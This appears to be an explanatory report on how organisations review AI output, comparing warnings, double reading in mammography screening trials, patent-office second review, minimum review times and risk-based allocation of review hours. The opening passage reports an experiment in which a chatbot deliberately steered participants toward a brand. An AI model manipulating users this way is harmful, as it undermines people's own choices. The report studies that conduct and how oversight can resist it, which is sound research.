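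*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot. At set points, the chatbot tried to steer them, for instance towards a particular brand. Participants followed the steering 71.7 percent of the time without help and 53.7 percent of the time when a warning appeared as it happened. A third group, who also had to write a reply to the warning, did not differ detectably from people who got no help. With only 30 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect an effect of the written reply. The experiment also tested resistance to manipulation, which is a different task from spotting mistakes.

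An exercise meant to counter bias also failed to improve the accuracy of doctors working without AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned physicians to solve a standard case with or without the exercise. The physicians believed that it worked, so an employer can't rely on reviewers' own opinion that a prompt makes them more careful.

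A 30-second wait adds more than eight hours to the review of 1,000 outputs. Reviewers with a quota will probably use the wait to work on another case, and they can answer a written prompt with the same sentence every time. The delay may have worked in the meal experiment because people had little else to do while they waited.

### Warnings about AI errors

A warning takes almost no time to read. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with 175 students and then 198 and 243 people recruited online. Participants played doctors who had to decide whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 10 of them, always those with the same close split, such as 40 percent dark and 60 percent light. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples:

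| Experiment | Warning | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 percent of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% | not tested |
| 3 | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, a third group read that 80 percent of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information put more favourably. Their error rate of 20 percent did not differ significantly from that of either other group. In the second and third experiments, the same warning nearly halved the errors in one and made no significant difference in the other. Warnings may help, but an organisation can't rely on them to reduce errors.

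The task in the third experiment was also easy, as people without AI had an error rate of only 4 percent. Participants who received AI advice could check it by glancing at the picture. A warning is most likely to work under those conditions and should help less when checking takes an hour of reading.

People who got no warning in the first experiment later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22 percent of the time. The true figure was 17 percent, so they had noticed its mistakes but still followed many of them. A reviewer can know how often an AI fails without knowing which answers to doubt. A warning that described the cases the AI tends to get wrong, such as "check samples that are close to an even split", might work better than a general one, but Vicente and Matute did not test this.

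The warning had a clearer effect in the last part of the third experiment, when everyone worked without the AI. People who had used the AI without a warning still made its mistake 24 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those who had read the warning and 6 percent for those who had never used the AI. In the first experiment, warnings did no detectable harm on samples where the AI was right. Reviewers working to a quota can still read a warning, but they may not have time to act on it.

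Changing the form of the advice may work better than warning people about it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased. This resembles the fact-checking experiment in which quotations without a verdict helped most. Forcing people to think seems to have worked less well for decisions of this kind. In a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog*, it did not reduce the effect of a biased AI.

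### Two readers and a third to settle disagreements

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If they disagree, a third radiologist or a joint meeting may decide, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. The careful reviewer from the first section, who catches 80 percent of faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound cases, can illustrate the possible gain. The table assumes that every reviewer is equally good and that their mistakes are unrelated:

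| Arrangement, for 100 cases | Misses (of 40) | False alarms (of 60) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 6 | 100 |
| Two reviewers, who reject if either objects | 1.6 | 11.4 | 200 |
| Two reviewers, and a third who settles disagreements | 4.2 | 1.7 | 224 |

The third reviewer sees only about 24 of the 100 cases but removes most of the false alarms. This arrangement is the only one in the table that reduces both kinds of error, but it takes more than twice as much work as a single review.

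Real reviewers gain less than this, because people with the same training tend to miss the same faults. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016, when the country's screening programme detected only about 70 percent of cancers despite double reading. Some of the rest were probably not visible yet, so more readers would not have found them.

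In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI served as one of the readers of mammograms, and radiologists did their own readings without seeing its results. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist and the AI together found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 9 percent). The trial also tested the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. A high AI score sent a mammogram to the joint meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it, and this arrangement did better than ordinary double reading.

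Under a quota, each reviewer may count on the other to catch what they miss. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, agreeing with it is the quickest way to finish. Software can hide that answer, as it hid the AI's results from the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD. The third reviewer, who settles disagreements, is harder to protect because disputed cases are usually difficult and take longer than average.

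### Letting AI decide which cases get two readers

An organisation can save time by having two people read only the riskiest cases. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested this on nearly 106,000 women. An AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

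In the MASAI trial, the AI marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University, so the radiologists' judgement was not independent of it. The trial combined AI help with a better use of radiologists' time, so its results can't show how much each contributed.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, including interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

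| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group also needed 44 percent less reading, and false alarms did not rise. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, as it was designed to do, but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

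The rise in sensitivity from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

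This design weakens oversight because the AI sends the second reader to the cases it has already scored as high-risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found by screening, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those harder-to-detect cancers would get a single reader, who might also read less carefully after seeing that the AI had marked nothing. A hospital could guard against this by also sending a random few percent of the low-scoring mammograms to a second reader.

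The trial shows that a health service can cut readings by 44 percent without a large rise in misses, but not what happens if managers then make each radiologist read faster. Managers of an office with a backlog would be tempted to do both.

### A second look at approvals

In 2000, after critics attacked the US patent office for granting weak patents on ways of doing business online, the office began a "second pair of eyes" review. Before an examiner could allow a business-method application, someone else had to check the decision.

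A second reviewer who checks only approvals can achieve as much as one who rereads every case. If the careful reviewer goes first and approves 62 of 100 cases, a second reviewer of equal ability reads only those 62. Misses fall from 8 to 1.6, and false alarms rise from 6 to 11.4. The results are the same when two people read every case and reject it if either objects, but that takes 200 reviews instead of 162. Nobody rechecks the refusals, so all of the first reviewer's false alarms remain. The design suits fields where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal.

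The grant rate for business methods fell sharply in the following years. This evidence is observational, and it can't show how many of the additional refusals were correct. The office tightened its search requirements for these applications at the same time, and the end of the dot-com boom may have changed what people filed. The extra check probably also changed examiners' behaviour, because allowing an application now meant more trouble. John Allison and Starling Hunter, who studied the programme in 2006, pointed out that applicants could avoid the extra review by wording an application so that the office classified it under a different technology.

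The European Patent Office makes three examiners formally responsible for each decision. In practice, one of them usually does the search and writes to the applicant, and the other two join before the final decision. The other two therefore act more as checkers of the first examiner's work than as independent reviewers.

If the first examiner spends 20 hours on a case and two colleagues spend one hour each, the panel adds only 10 percent to the total time. An hour is long enough to test the first examiner's reasoning but too short to repeat the search, so the colleagues will probably miss any document that the first examiner missed. If the office then raises its targets, the colleagues' hours are the easiest to cut, because the file shows the same signatures however long they spent.

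Comparisons with US decisions can't show how much the panels help, because the European office also spends more on each application and applies its own law.

### Giving reasons for approval

US examiners must explain every rejection but can usually allow an application without giving reasons. Requiring reasons for both decisions would make approval less of a shortcut. The experiment with greenhouse gas figures supports this indirectly, because participants flagged fewer figures when they had to type in corrections. If extra work discourages people from choosing an option, requiring equal work for both decisions should make reviewers more willing to reject. They would then miss fewer errors but might raise more false alarms.

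The reasons must be specific to be useful. An examiner can write that a hose clamp "appears to be new" without opening any documents. But to name the closest earlier clamp and say that it lacks a hook that releases itself when the clamp tightens, the examiner must have found and read at least one relevant patent. A colleague can also check that statement in a few minutes.

If writing a specific reason for each allowance takes 15 minutes, an examiner who allows four applications a fortnight spends an hour on it, or about 1 percent of their time. A reviewer who has six minutes to check each item of AI output would spend a sixth of that time on even a one-minute explanation, leaving less time for checking.

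Under a quota, reviewers resort to stock phrases. They can now also ask an AI to write their reasons, and it may produce a specific, convincing explanation of a check that nobody made. An employer could reduce this risk by asking for evidence that is hard to produce without checking, such as the page of the source document that confirms a figure, although an AI with access to the document could supply that too.

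### Minimum time and limits on intake

A protected minimum is an amount of time per case that managers can't cut when work piles up. The evidence for it is observational and indirect. Studies of examiners' promotions suggest that a protected minimum would reduce misses, but they didn't test one, and they provide little evidence about false alarms. The experiments on AI advice are less encouraging, since people who took longer sometimes rejected more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

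Building a minimum review time into the workload works better than locking the "approve" button for five minutes, because a reviewer can leave a locked page open and do something else. A team with 100 hours and a minimum of 15 minutes per output can review at most 400 outputs. If the AI produces 1,000, the managers have to decide openly what happens to the other 600. Employers can also apply the minimum to the average review time over a fortnight, so that reviewers can finish easy cases quickly and spend longer on hard ones.

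A minimum of this kind therefore also needs a limit on intake. The limit should account for size, as Naito proposes, because an application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. If the limit counted only applications, applicants could put more into each one.

Naito's argument applies to institutions that take submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and journals. A company that checks its own AI's output has an easier task, because it controls how much the AI produces. It can stop the AI whenever more than, say, 50 outputs are waiting for review.

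A limit makes people wait longer, and its weakness is that managers can lift it. Long queues bring complaints, while missed errors may stay hidden for years, so managers under pressure are more likely to raise the limit than to keep it.

### How to spend 100 hours

Suppose a team has 100 hours to review 1,000 AI outputs. It could give every output a six-minute check, or choose 100 outputs and give each an independent one-hour review. One hundred of the outputs are high-risk, such as large payments, and contain 20 serious faults that would each cost $10,000. The other 900 contain 30 minor faults that would each cost $500. The six-minute check catches 30 percent of faults and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound outputs. The one-hour review catches 80 percent of faults and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound outputs.

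| Use of the 100 hours | Serious faults caught (of 20) | Minor faults caught (of 30) | False alarms | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light check of all 1,000 | 6 | 9 | 19 | $64,500 |
| Deep check of the 100 high-risk outputs | 16 | 0 | 8 | $160,000 |
| Deep check of 100 chosen at random | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.5 | $17,200 |

The deep check of high-risk outputs prevents more than twice as much loss as the light check, although it catches only one more fault. A deep check of a random sample prevents the least loss, because nine tenths of the faults are outside the sample.

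The deep check prevents more harm when:

s × D > d

Here s is the share of all expected harm in the chosen outputs, D is the deep check's detection rate, and d is the light check's. With the rates in the example, the chosen tenth must contain more than 37.5 percent of the harm (0.30 / 0.80), and it contains 93 percent.

A light check is better when harm is spread evenly or when faults are quick to see. If a six-minute light check caught 60 percent of faults, the tenth chosen for the deep check would have to contain 75 percent of the harm for the deep check to do as well. If faults were hard to see and the light check caught only 10 percent, that tenth would need to contain only 12.5 percent of the harm.

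Whether the deep check is better depends on how well the team can identify the outputs likely to do the most harm. If the 100 chosen outputs contained only 10 of the 20 serious faults, the deep check would prevent a loss of $80,000, still more than the light check. If they contained 5, it would prevent $40,000, and the light check would be better. A risk ranking can miss the faults that matter most, as it did with the interval cancers that got low AI scores.

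The team could protect itself by spending 90 hours on high-risk outputs and 10 on a random sample of the rest. This would reduce the losses prevented by about $16,000, to $144,000. Ten outputs per round are too few to show much on their own, but after a year of monthly rounds the team would have checked 120 and should know whether the supposedly safe outputs contain serious faults.

A quota affects the two methods differently. If the number of outputs doubles and the hours stay the same, each light check shrinks to three minutes. Deep checks can still take an hour each, but they cover only 5 percent of the outputs. Managers can see this fall in coverage more easily than the shorter light checks, because it appears in the records.

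### When the AI is better than the reviewer

If the AI is more accurate than the person checking it, independence can make the result worse, because the reviewer may prefer their own judgement to a better one. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI reading alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

People often give an AI's advice too little weight, as radiologists did with an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar experiment with simpler recommendations, in which participants also held on to their first assessments, although AI is often more accurate than people. Overconfidence may distort a person's own judgement and also make them give it too much weight. Asking reviewers for a first judgement could lead them to give it even more weight.

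A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI and a reviewer each decide whether to approve 100 benefit claims. The AI decides 95 correctly and the reviewer 86. The reviewer might be right on four of the five claims the AI got wrong, or might get the same five wrong along with nine others.

| | Mostly different mistakes | Same mistakes and more |
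|---|---|---|
| Claims on which they disagree | 17 | 9 |
| Correct if the reviewer has the last word | 86 | 86 |
| Correct if the AI has the last word | 95 | 95 |
| Correct if a third person settles disagreements and is right 90 percent of the time | 97 | 94 |

Giving the reviewer the last word lowers accuracy by 9 points in both cases. Having a third person check the claims on which the reviewer and the AI disagree raises accuracy to 97 percent, but only if the reviewer's mistakes differ from the AI's. If the reviewer makes all the AI's mistakes, even a perfect third person could do no better than the AI alone. To beat the AI alone, the third person must be right about more than 76 percent of the disputed claims, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

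ICT&health's *Collaboration between humans and AI improves the diagnostic process* reports that people and AI made systematically different mistakes in a study of medical diagnosis, so each could make up for the other's failures. The study used written case descriptions instead of real patients. But in the tests on general knowledge, long documents and science, the AI was wrong and most people were right on only 9 percent of questions.

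A reviewer is more likely to make different mistakes from the AI if they have different information or use a different method. For example, a doctor who examines the patient has evidence that an AI can't get from the X-ray. Someone reviewing AI-written code can run it on real data, and someone reviewing a benefit decision can phone the applicant.

An employer can test how often reviewers make the same mistakes as the AI by recording their answers to a sample of cases before they see the AI's, then establishing the right answers later. If the reviewers were right in most of the cases the AI got wrong, their separate judgement is worth paying for. If they were right in hardly any, the employer would do better to use automatic tests or reviewers with different expertise.
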